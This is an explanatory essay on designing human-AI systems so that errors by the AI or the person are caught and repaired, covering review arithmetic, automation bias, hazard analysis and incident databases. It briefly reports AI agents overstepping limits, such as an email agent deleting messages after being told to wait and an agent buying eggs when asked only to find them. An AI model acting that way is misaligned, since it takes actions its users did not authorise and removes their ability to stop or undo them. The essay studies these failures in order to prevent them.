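# Designing human-AI systems for failure: when the AI or the person is wrong, and how the system recovers

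## What failure means when a person and an AI work together

In a human-AI system, a person and an AI program share a task. A radiologist may read scans on which software has marked suspicious spots, an office worker may have a chatbot draft a contract, and a driver may sit ready to take over a car that steers itself. Both the person and the AI make errors. Designing the system for failure means deciding beforehand who can notice an error, whether anyone can still stop the action, and how much of it anyone can undo. Psychologists and engineers were already working on this problem for process plants and cockpits in the early 1980s.

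In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an AI agent, on her email. (An agent is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal and acts on files, accounts or machines.) She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Then she connected it to her real inbox, which was larger, and it deleted more than 200 emails. She tried to stop it from her phone but couldn't. "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes.

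Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* relays Yue's explanation that the inbox was too big. When a long session fills the amount of text a model can take in at once, the software condenses the earlier part to make room, and the order to wait apparently dropped out. The public record rests on her posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is more cautious about the damage, saying only that the agent attempted to delete emails. Losing an instruction is an ordinary error that people make all the time. This one was serious because the order to wait evidently existed only as a sentence in the conversation, with no lock on the delete function behind it, and because the one stop that worked was on a different machine from the one in her hand.

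### Errors, failures and reliance

An *error* is an output, belief or action, by either the AI or the person, that is wrong for the task. A *failure* is an error that reaches the result or harms someone because nothing caught or repaired it. Many serious errors never become failures. *The gate that was never there* (Churchill, 2026) retells a CNN story about a false intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026. A chatbot had compiled the report from open sources and intercepted signals, and it placed parts for a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship. Planes were in the air and a boarding party was ready when officials realised where the report had come from, and the boarding did not go ahead. This grave error narrowly avoided becoming a failure, but Churchill objects that no check stood between the report and the operation, so the escape seems to owe more to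 luck than to the system's design.

How bad a failure is depends on the setting as much as on the error. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) gives an example from nuclear decommissioning. A robot arm that grips a sharp object badly usually suffers only superficial damage. Inside a glovebox, a sealed chamber for handling radioactive material, the same bad grip can tear the arm's protective layer, expose its insides to radiation, or even breach the containment.

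Errors also differ in where they start. A *slip* is a right intention carried out wrongly, as when a reviewer means to click "reject" but clicks "approve", or an agent plans to use the correct folder but enters a different one in its command. A *mistake* is a wrong intention or belief carried out as meant. (For an AI, "intention" here can simply mean the plan it is following.) Yue's agent made a mistake, because once the order to wait was gone, its plan was to delete. The person or AI that slips can often notice at once, because the action does not match the plan. A mistake is harder to notice because the action does match the plan, so it usually takes another person or some outside evidence to expose it.

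*Over-reliance* is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe individual decisions and are a poor guide to someone's general attitude. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate system over-relies only on the few occasions when it is wrong. Reducing one kind of error also tends to increase the other. A warning that makes people suspicious of every output will reduce over-reliance but may well increase under-reliance by more.

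### The four combinations

On any one case, the AI can be right or wrong, and so can the judgement the person would have reached alone. This gives four situations, and the system needs something different in each.

| | The person is right | The person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Let the work through quickly; further checks only cost time | Put the AI's answer, with its grounds, in front of the person in a form that can change their mind |
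| The AI is wrong | Give the person the evidence, the time and the authority to override | Have something outside both of them catch the error, or keep the damage small and reversible |

Most discussion of human oversight concerns the bottom left cell, where the person corrects the AI's mistake. In the top right, the AI is right and the person is wrong, and a design that lets people override the AI easily makes this failure worse. Disagreement between the AI and the person signals that someone should look again, but in the bottom right, where both are wrong, they may be wrong in the same way, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Comparing the two answers more carefully won't reveal the error. That takes a test, a sensor or a second source that does not depend on what misled them.

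Nobody knows at the time which cell they are in, so a designer has to choose one set of rules for all four and accept that a change that helps in one cell can hurt in another.

### The arithmetic of review

A little algebra shows how this trade works. Suppose an AI produces outputs and a person reviews every one. Let *a* be the AI's error rate, *m* the share of its errors that the reviewer misses, *r* the share of noticed errors that someone successfully repairs, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Then

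$$\text{failure rate} = a[m + (1-m)(1-r)] + (1-a)f$$

The first term counts the AI's errors that get through, because the reviewer missed them or the repair failed. The second counts good outputs that the reviewer spoiled.

With *a* = 5%, *r* = 90% and *f* = 1%, 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong. If the reviewer misses 40% of these errors, 200 go through. The reviewer notices the other 300 but fails to fix 30, which leaves 230 errors. The reviewer also wrongly overrides 95 of the 9,500 correct outputs, so the total is 325 failures, or 3.25%, compared with 5% without review. If the reviewer becomes careless and misses 80% of the errors, 400 go through and 10 more are noticed but not fixed. With the same 95 wrong overrides, the total is 505 failures, or 5.05%. This is slightly worse than having no review, and the review also costs money.

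Review removes *a*(1 − *m*)*r* failures and adds (1 − *a*)*f*, so it helps only when the first quantity is larger. With the numbers above, review breaks even at a miss rate of about 79%. If the AI improves until *a* is 1% while the attentive reviewer's *m* stays at 40%, the reviewer prevents 54 failures in 10,000 but causes 99, raising the failure rate from 1% for the AI alone to 1.45%. A reviewer who reduces failures with a mediocre model can therefore increase them with a good one, unless *f* falls as well (here, to below roughly 0.55%).

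These numbers are illustrative, and the real values of *m* and *f* have to be measured for each task. The formula also treats all failures as equally bad, which they rarely are. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong override, even the careless reviewer above does more good than harm, because the 90 errors they repair outweigh the 95 good outputs they spoil.

Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin give a more optimistic calculation. They suppose that a task goes wrong 5% of the time and that recovery fails 5% of the time, and multiply the two to get a failure rate of 0.25%. They offer this as a simplified example and add that real interactions often allow several chances to recover. The multiplication is correct, but the second 5% has to cover failures to notice an error as well as failures to repair it. That is the whole bracket in the formula, *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*), which comes to 46%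 for the attentive reviewer above. The calculation also sets *f* to zero. A recovery rate of 95% is possible where errors are obvious, as when a robot drops what it was holding, but it is hard to achieve where a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

The second problem with multiplying is that it assumes independence. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin cite psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of defence has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Adding layers reduces the risk quickly if the holes fall in different places, but often they don't. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* warns against treating machine-learning errors as random. A train's obstacle detector may be 99.99% accurate on average and still consistently miss wheelchair users, and several models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes.

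People can also share blind spots with models. A blurred image, for example, is hard for both. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of the AI's errors. If their misses are independent, only 16% of the errors get past both. If they miss the same hard cases, 40% still get through, and the second reviewer adds only their own wrong overrides. So *m* has to be measured on the errors this AI actually makes, because a reviewer's general accuracy is a poor substitute. The chapter's example of a better second layer is a motion sensor that detects when a train is leaning dangerously in a curve. The sensor measures what the train is doing instead of repeating the speed controller's calculation.

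### Bainbridge's ironies

So far *m* and *r* have been fixed numbers. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the standard argument that they change, and that automation itself pushes them the wrong way. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about process plants where automatic controllers handled normal running and an operator stood by for the rest. She observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate whatever can be automated and leave people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

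Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can change the level of a process smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After long enough spent only watching, an experienced operator makes the same mistakes, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. Nor do they keep track of what the process is doing now. Operators on manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but someone just summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Because something unusual is wrong and needs unusual action, the person taking over has to be more skilled and less busy than average.

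Watching the computer, she argues, is close to impossible. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the company installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than the operator can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

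Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would not have that experience. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define an irony in her sense as a solution that makes the problem worse, and they apply the idea to their own field's remedies, including training and procedures.

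The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument directly to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person monitors them. Some details do not carry over, since a lawyer reviewing a draft contract has no hand movements to get rusty. The points about fading knowledge, the missing picture of the current state and the failure of attention still apply outside a control room. The point about checking is weaker where results are much easier to check than to produce. For example, a programmer can run tests on code without retracing how the AI wrote it. Where no such test exists, Bainbridge's argument implies that a lower *a* will tend to bring a higher *m* and a lower *r*, which offsets some of the gain from a better model.

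### Why better models do not end the problem

Some of it could still be worth having, and if *a* fell to nearly nothing, the rest would hardly matter. The best recent evidence on whether *a* has fallen that far for simple tasks comes from Google. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. A typical one shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in 136 families, each made up of a seed question and three close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The study also measured consistency by giving each model four attempts at every question and counting a family only if all 16 answers were right (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On that measure, the same five averaged 85.8%, and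 the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%.

The top five models each solved every family at least once, so their failures did not come from a missing ability. Across all models, nearly three quarters of wrong answers came from misreading images, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning time helped far less with these errors than with text.

The scores also show that the model's errors are not independent. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The observed average is far higher because the errors are concentrated in certain families. This helps anyone who can identify those families, but it makes asking the same model again a less reliable way to catch errors, since a question it has just got wrong is more likely than most to go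 wrong again.

These percentages are not everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed, which tilts the exam towards known weaknesses. The exam also tests single answers, whereas agents chain many steps together. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that small error rates compound, so an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will fail a 23-step task more often than it succeeds, if errors are independent and none are repaired. The failure rate would be lower if errors clustered together or if the agent noticed and fixed its own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on whole pieces of work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

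Faisal reports that the human raters who tried the exam's seed questions averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models. If such a person's errors are independent of those of a model that scores 97%, the model will be right and the person wrong about three times as often as the reverse. Someone who carefully checks an answer should do better than someone answering from scratch, but a reviewer who simply overrode the model whenever they disagreed would make the results worse.

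## Working out in advance what can go wrong

Anyone checking a strong model needs to know where it tends to fail, or their corrections may do more harm than good. Designers can find out some of this before the system goes into use. They list the errors the AI and the staff could make, work out the consequences of each, and decide where a check is worth adding. Safety engineers have long done this for aircraft and nuclear plants, while designers of everyday software have mostly worked from guidelines.

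### What the guidelines cover

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, sets out twelve principles for software in which either the person or the program can take the next step. Several concern wrong guesses. The program should limit the harm from a poor guess, let people start or stop its help easily, and ask what they want when their goal is unclear. It should also do less when its guess is uncertain, because a small step that is correct helps more than a larger one that somebody has to undo. Horvitz's test case, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it couldn't identify the day, it showed the whole week in the calendar.

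To choose between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz puts a value on four outcomes: the program acts or doesn't, and the user wanted it to or didn't. Let *B* be what the user gains when the program takes an action they wanted, compared with doing nothing, and let *C* be what they lose when it takes one they did not want. Acting is worthwhile once the probability that they want it exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

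If an unwanted calendar window annoys people about as much as a wanted one helps them, the program should open it only when the user is more than 50% likely to want it. If an unwanted cancellation does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 90%. The thresholds change if the program can also ask first. Suppose a wanted action gains 10 points and an unwanted one loses 90, while asking first gains 8 points if the user wanted the action and loses 2 if they didn't. The program should then do nothing when the probability is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and about 98%, and act only above that.

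*C* is the useful quantity for foreseeing failures, because the designer has to estimate how bad an error would be before it happens. LookOut kept *C* low by leaving a draft that the user could edit before saving. An agent that writes straight into a live booking system has a much larger *C*. The probability covers only whether the user wants the action, not whether the program will carry it out well.

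Twenty years later, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, condensed 168 recommendations from industry, the press and research into 18 guidelines. Eight of the 18 match principles of Horvitz's. Five of the 18 form a group called "when wrong". Under these five, people should be able to call up, dismiss and correct the AI easily, and find out why it did what it did. When the AI is unsure of their goal, it should ask or offer a more limited service.

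Amershi and colleagues had 49 design practitioners look for examples in 20 popular products, and they found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. This shows that practitioners can recognise the guidelines in real products, but the team did not measure whether products that follow them cause less harm. The products were tools such as music recommenders, autocomplete and route planners, where a person can usually ignore a bad suggestion. An earlier draft had separate guidelines on telling the user when to take control and on falling back to a human. The team found few applications for these in the products it inspected, so it merged both into the guideline about doubt. For an agent or a car, they should probably be separate guidelines. The team expects that high-risk fields such as robot-assisted surgery may need specialised guidelines.

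*Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of Google PAIR's People + AI Guidebook, classifies errors by who notices them. A *context error* occurs when the system works as intended but makes a wrong assumption about the user, as when a friend's flight confirmation adds an event to your calendar. A *background error* occurs when neither the user nor the system notices that something is wrong, as when a search engine returns a false result and the reader believes it. Complaints and ratings will not reveal background errors, so Google PAIR recommends a separate quality-assurance process to find them. The chapter also lists conditions that raise the risk of error (a novice user, divided attention, low system confidence, few acceptable outcomes) and warns that handing control back to the user can be dangerous, for instance when navigation fails in rush-hour traffic in an unfamiliar city.

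In *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) sorted 194 guidelines from Microsoft, Google and Apple and found 26 about errors. They judged many of the 194 "clearly aspirational rather than practical". A more basic limit is that guidelines describe what any product should offer, so the designer has to analyse a particular product to learn which errors it will make and what effect each would have.

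### Going through the parts

Suppose a hospital clinic uses an AI agent to rebook appointments. When a doctor will be away, a receptionist tells the agent which day to clear. The agent reads the referral notes, picks a new slot for each of that day's 24 patients, updates the booking system, texts the patients and sends the receptionist a summary.

*Failure modes and effects analysis*, or FMEA, examines such a system part by part. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a procedure in which analysts list the components, the ways each can fail, and how each failure would affect the rest of the system. They record each failure in its own row of a table, along with likely causes, ways to detect it and possible remedies. "The text is wrong" is too broad for one row, because a text can go to the wrong patient, give the wrong date or never arrive, and each of these has a different effect and remedy. To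 help find such failures, analysts can borrow from a related method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), and combine each output with prompts such as "no", "part of", "late" and "other than". For the clinic's texts, "part of" might suggest a message that gives the new date but doesn't mention that the appointment has moved to another building.

In the common scored version, analysts rate each row from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard the failure is to detect, then multiply the three to get a *risk priority number*. They might give an urgent patient's slot being weeks too late 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, which makes 144. A clumsily worded text might get 2 for severity, 9 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, since nobody at the clinic reads the texts. That also makes 144, so the two failures get the same priority even though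 the delay is far more dangerous.

The scores are only ranks. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning. It can also make the wrong repair look better. Lowering the likelihood of the clumsy text from 9 to 4 reduces its product by 80, while halving the already low likelihood of the dangerous delay reduces its product by 72. It is safer to look at every row with high severity, whatever its product, and use the other scores to decide what to do about it.

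The likelihood and detection scores are especially unreliable for AI. Because a model's errors cluster in certain kinds of case, a single likelihood for "misreads the referral" may be far too low for handwritten letters and too high for typed ones. The detection score depends on people, and Bainbridge's argument implies that they will get worse at catching errors as they spend longer watching a system that is nearly always right, so a score set in the design meeting may be out of date a year later.

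### When every part works

FMEA starts from a part that fails, but accidents also happen when every part works as specified. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft coming in to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the vibration sets off the touchdown signal. The computer registers a landing and disables the thruster while the craft is still in the air.

*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, is designed to find such cases. Leveson (2013), in *STPA Primer*, writes that it has the same goal as other hazard analyses but is based on a different theory of what causes accidents. The theory treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and gets feedback from it. It chooses commands using its *process model*, which is its current representation of the process. The lander's command followed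 correctly from a wrong process model, which in a person would be called a mistake rather than a slip.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps, which for the clinic might run as follows.

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient coming to harm through delayed care. They then name the hazards, the states of the system that lead to those losses and that designers can control. One hazard is a patient whose next appointment is later than their condition allows.
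2. **Model the control structure.** The receptionist instructs the agent, and the agent changes bookings and texts patients. Feedback comes back through the patients' replies, the booking system and the agent's summary.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For every command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They ask how each unsafe command could come about.

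*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four types of controller error to look for in step three: the controller fails to give a command that safety requires, gives an unsafe one, gives one too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, if the agent fails to give the command "cancel the old slot", a patient travels to see a doctor who is away. If it gives the command for someone who must be seen this week, that person's treatment is delayed. If it cancels before securing a new slot and then crashes, the patient has no appointment. If it stops after 15 of the 24 patients, nine still have appointments on a day when the doctor is away.

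Step four identifies the wrong beliefs. Suppose the messaging service reports a text as "sent" once it has left the server, and the agent takes this to mean that the patient knows. A patient who has changed their number then never hears about the move, and the receptionist, reading "24 patients notified", has the same false belief as the agent. The service, the agent and the booking system have all worked as specified, so an FMEA row headed "messaging service fails" would not have caught the problem. Analysts often find this step hard, and Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios to help newcomers who get stuck and to make gaps easier to see.

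STPA suits human-AI systems because it puts the person and the AI in the same diagram, and the analyst asks the same questions about both. But it requires more judgement, because someone has to decide where the system ends and which beliefs matter. *Planning for Mistakes* correctly says that none of the older methods guarantees a complete list of what can go wrong, and there is no reason to think STPA does.

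### Failures between the person and the machine

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (December 2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, focus on the points where information passes between a person and an autonomous system. Their method has five steps. Analysts draw the work as a diagram with a separate lane for each party, then mark each point where one passes information to the other. They apply a general list of failure types to each point and rewrite those types to fit the specific job. Finally, they trace the causes and effects of each failure.

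Analysts can use two sets of questions to identify types of failure. The first covers whether the person is using the output as the designer intended, or misusing, abusing or ignoring it. The second covers the machine's accuracy and bias, whether the same input gives the same output, whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, how the system reports its confidence, and whether performance declines gradually near the limits of what it was built for.

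Larwood and colleagues use the example of an imaginary assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The example draws on a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and an overloaded controller missed a chance to land it sooner. The failure they analyse is that the controller cannot understand the assistant's recommendation in time. Tracing backwards from this failure, they find two possible causes: unusual data at the edge of the assistant's range, or a sequence that keeps changing in response to small updates. Tracing forwards, they find that the controller may start to ignore the assistant altogether, or may follow a recommendation without understanding it. The same defect in the display can therefore lead one controller to rely on the assistant too little and another to rely on it too much, and a remedy aimed only at over-reliance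 would not help the first controller.

They also point out that one part of a system can reduce a failure or make it worse. If the recommendation flickers, a display that waits for it to settle before updating will reduce the problem, while a second unstable program that uses it as input may make the problem worse. The method has no fixed procedure for tracing these effects, and the paper includes no test of whether analysts who use the method find more failures than those who don't.

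### What has already gone wrong

All of these methods depend on what analysts can imagine, so records of real failures are a useful supplement. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (November 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted 695 documented incidents by how the interaction broke down between an AI agent and the people using or encountering it. They define "agent" broadly to include chatbots, voice assistants and driver-assistance systems.

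The team started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched by product name, by the tag "agentic" and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, which left 950 candidates after duplicates were removed. They read the reports on each candidate and dropped 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no breakdown between the agent and people. They then screened 280 of the records the search had not picked up and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of all that qualified. All 23 fitted the existing categories, though, so the list of categories is probably more reliable than the totals.

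Two researchers built the categories by describing what had broken down in each of 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouping the descriptions. The team split, merged and redefined the groups over more than sixteen rounds, then arranged the final 12 "failure modes" in stages borrowed from Amershi and colleagues. To test the scheme, the two researchers independently coded 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the mode. An incident can show several modes, so the counts add up to more than the 695 incidents. The researchers also coded autonomy, which is low when the user takes part in each thing the AI contributes and high when the AI proceeds by itself while the user delegates, approves or watches.

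| Stage | Failure mode | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
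| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |

The "when wrong" rows cover the stages at which an error could have been noticed, stopped or corrected. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, someone could see it but had no real chance to stop it. In 42, a person tried to stop the AI or take over but did not regain control. In also 42, the people affected could not undo the action or get it put right.

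These figures describe what journalists and the public reported, and Wang and colleagues say the figures do not estimate how common each failure is. The record over-represents severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news. An incident can enter a database only after somebody has noticed it, so the 152 failures counted as undetected are errors that people discovered late, and the count omits Google's background errors, which nobody ever discovers. Slow harms are also easy to miss in a collection of incidents. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) draws its list from published research instead, and the list includes loss of skill, unclear accountability and stress from keeping up with the technology.

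Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on the *configuration*, meaning how an organisation has deployed the AI. It matters how much the agent does between the points where a person is involved, whether a person is involved before the step with serious consequences, and whether anyone can reverse the effect. For example, an agent asked to find cheap eggs bought them, whereas one that could only report would have returned a list. In the "no timely intervention" row, 54 of the 60 incidents were at high autonomy, which fits this account. A person usually has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before it has consequences, but an agent may have finished acting before anyone looks.

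The study didn't test the claim directly. A direct test would give the same model the same task under different configurations, as Wang and colleagues recommend for future evaluations. Their incidents span 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones come mostly from the later years, so some of the contrast may reflect newer products or changing news coverage. The two autonomy bands are also coarse. A system counts as high autonomy whether the user approves a plan beforehand or only sees a summary afterwards, although only in the first case does the user have a chance to prevent a failure. The finding that all 12 modes occur at both levels also depends partly on how the researchers defined the categories.

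The claim is still convincing for stopping and undoing, because a model cannot spend money through an account it has no access to, however badly it errs. It is weaker for noticing failures, because three quarters of the undetected ones occurred at low autonomy, where the user took part in each contribution. Those failures were often hard to notice because the output looked just like a correct one, and both a better model and a better check could have helped.

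### The clinic, three times over

Wang and colleagues suggest that, for each failure mode, designers ask what users know about the agent's authority, what they can see while it runs, what limits they can set beforehand, how long they have before an action takes effect, whether they can undo the action, and what the agent carries into its next task. A shorter set of questions is enough for the clinic, provided the designers ask them about the staff's errors as well as the agent's. Here are three invented cases.

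| | The agent errs | The receptionist errs | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | It treats a wound check due in two weeks as routine and moves it back by six | They type the 14th instead of the 21st, and the agent clears the wrong day | They coded an urgent referral as routine; the agent skims the letter and accepts the code |
| Who would notice? | The patient, if they know the check is urgent | The doctor, in an empty clinic on the 14th | Perhaps the GP who wrote the referral |
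| How soon? | The same day if the patient rings, otherwise when the wound gets worse | On the 14th, unless someone spots the date earlier | Possibly weeks |
| Who can stop it? | The receptionist, until the texts go out | The receptionist, or the agent if it checks the staff rota | Anyone with access, but nobody has a reason to |
| What can be undone? | The booking, if the old slot is still free; the text needs a second text | Most bookings if someone notices in time, none on the day itself | The booking, but not the lost weeks |
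| Who is harmed? | One patient | Up to 48 patients | One patient, perhaps seriously |

The agent's error is hard to see among 23 correct changes. The message "24 patients rebooked" is accurate but doesn't help the receptionist find the error. A list of the rebooked patients, with the longest delays first and the reason for each referral, would give the receptionist a fair chance of catching it before the texts go out.

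The receptionist's slip does the most widespread damage. The agent moves 24 people's appointments for no reason, and another 24 people travel to see a doctor who isn't there. A more capable model that followed the instruction faithfully would do the same. Letting the agent compare the date with the staff rota and ask about any mismatch helps, because the AI then checks the person's work.

When the receptionist enters the wrong code and the agent misreads the letter, the agent appears to confirm the code, so nothing prompts anyone to look again. A *fault tree*, which traces a harm back to the events that must combine to cause it, shows that the urgent patient waits too long only if both errors occur. If each error happened independently to one patient in 100, both would happen to one in 10,000. But an agent that sees "routine" before it opens the letter may be more likely to read the letter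 as routine. If it then accepts nine wrong codes out of ten, both errors happen to 90 patients in 10,000. Having the agent judge the letter before it sees the code would make the two errors more independent, and a simple program could flag any disagreement for the receptionist.

If the letter is vague, the two may still agree on the wrong answer. The patient or the GP has the remaining evidence, so the text could ask patients to ring if their doctor told them to expect an earlier date. People who were never at risk will also ring, and the clinic needs someone to take those extra calls.

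## How people notice, or miss, the AI's errors

To catch an AI's error, a reviewer needs a reason to check that output, evidence that doesn't come from the AI, time to compare the two, and enough knowledge to understand the comparison. The clinic's receptionist, reading "24 patients rebooked", may have the time and knowledge, but the message gives them no reason to check it and includes no independent evidence to compare it with.

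Wang and colleagues list a Deloitte Australia report as an undetected failure. Deloitte produced the A$440,000 report for a government department using tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, and an academic outside the firm found the errors only after publication. Anyone could have checked by looking up the judgment or searching a library catalogue, and the fee would have covered the time. Most likely nobody saw a reason to check, because an invented reference has an author, a year and a plausible title, just like a real one, and seems odd only to someone who knows the literature.

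The other incident involved Lovable, a company whose agent builds web applications from plain-language descriptions. The agent wrote an access check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. No step between writing the code and publishing it caught the error, and one application exposed 18,697 user records. Many people use such a service because they can't program, so they couldn't have found the error by reading the code. They could have found it in a minute by opening a private page without logging in, but few people think to do that unless they already distrust the access check.

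### Two rates

Researchers can measure how well people catch errors with two rates:

$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}} \qquad \text{under-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{correct outputs rejected}}{\text{all correct outputs}}$$

These are *m* and *f* in the failure-rate formula. A study needs to measure both, because a person who rejects everything the AI suggests has a perfect over-reliance rate of zero.

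In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always ...* (2024), Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues asked 18 people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, whether a program had correctly named the bird in a photograph. The program was wrong in half the cases. It explained each answer by showing similar photographs from its training data. Participants accepted 40% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the correct ones.

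Those rates probably would not hold for a program that is wrong 5% of the time, because people who expect fewer errors check less carefully and reject less. If the rates did hold, people reviewing 10,000 outputs would accept 200 of the 500 wrong ones and reject about 1,400 of the 9,500 correct ones.

### Why vigilance falls as reliability rises

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. In one aviation study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would not. People can also miss a problem because no alarm has sounded. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers had a device that warned them when aircraft were on course to come too close. When it failed near the end, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they worked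 without it.

People become less vigilant partly because checking a reliable system rarely turns up an error. Suppose each check takes three minutes. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer finds one error an hour. At 1% they find one every five hours, and at 0.1% one every 50 hours. A reviewer with other work to do has a sensible reason to check less, and each check that finds nothing strengthens that reason. But the AI's errors cluster in certain kinds of cases, where a check is more likely to find one.

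People tend to miss more of an automated system's faults when they are also doing another task by hand. They tend to miss more, too, when the system's reliability is constant than when it varies over time. Experience and practice don't remove this tendency. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, people also defer to an output more when it is harder to verify independently, which would mean they check least where errors are hardest to spot.

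### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers rarely know which AI outputs were wrong in real work, so they often run experiments that deliberately include errors. In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that every scan came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten scans, to establish the product's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often the radiologists' own grades were wrong.

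| Readers | Wrong grade after a correct suggestion | Wrong grade after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% |

The middle column is the under-reliance rate, because a reader who gives a wrong grade after a correct suggestion has rejected that suggestion. This rate hardly changes with experience. The right-hand column is an upper limit on the over-reliance rate, because a reader can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong grade. This limit falls by about 26 points from the least to the most experienced group. Experience seems to have helped readers tell good suggestions from bad ones without making them more suspicious of suggestions in general. But nobody graded scans without a suggestion, so it is unclear from this study how many of the wrong grades the readers would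 have given anyway.

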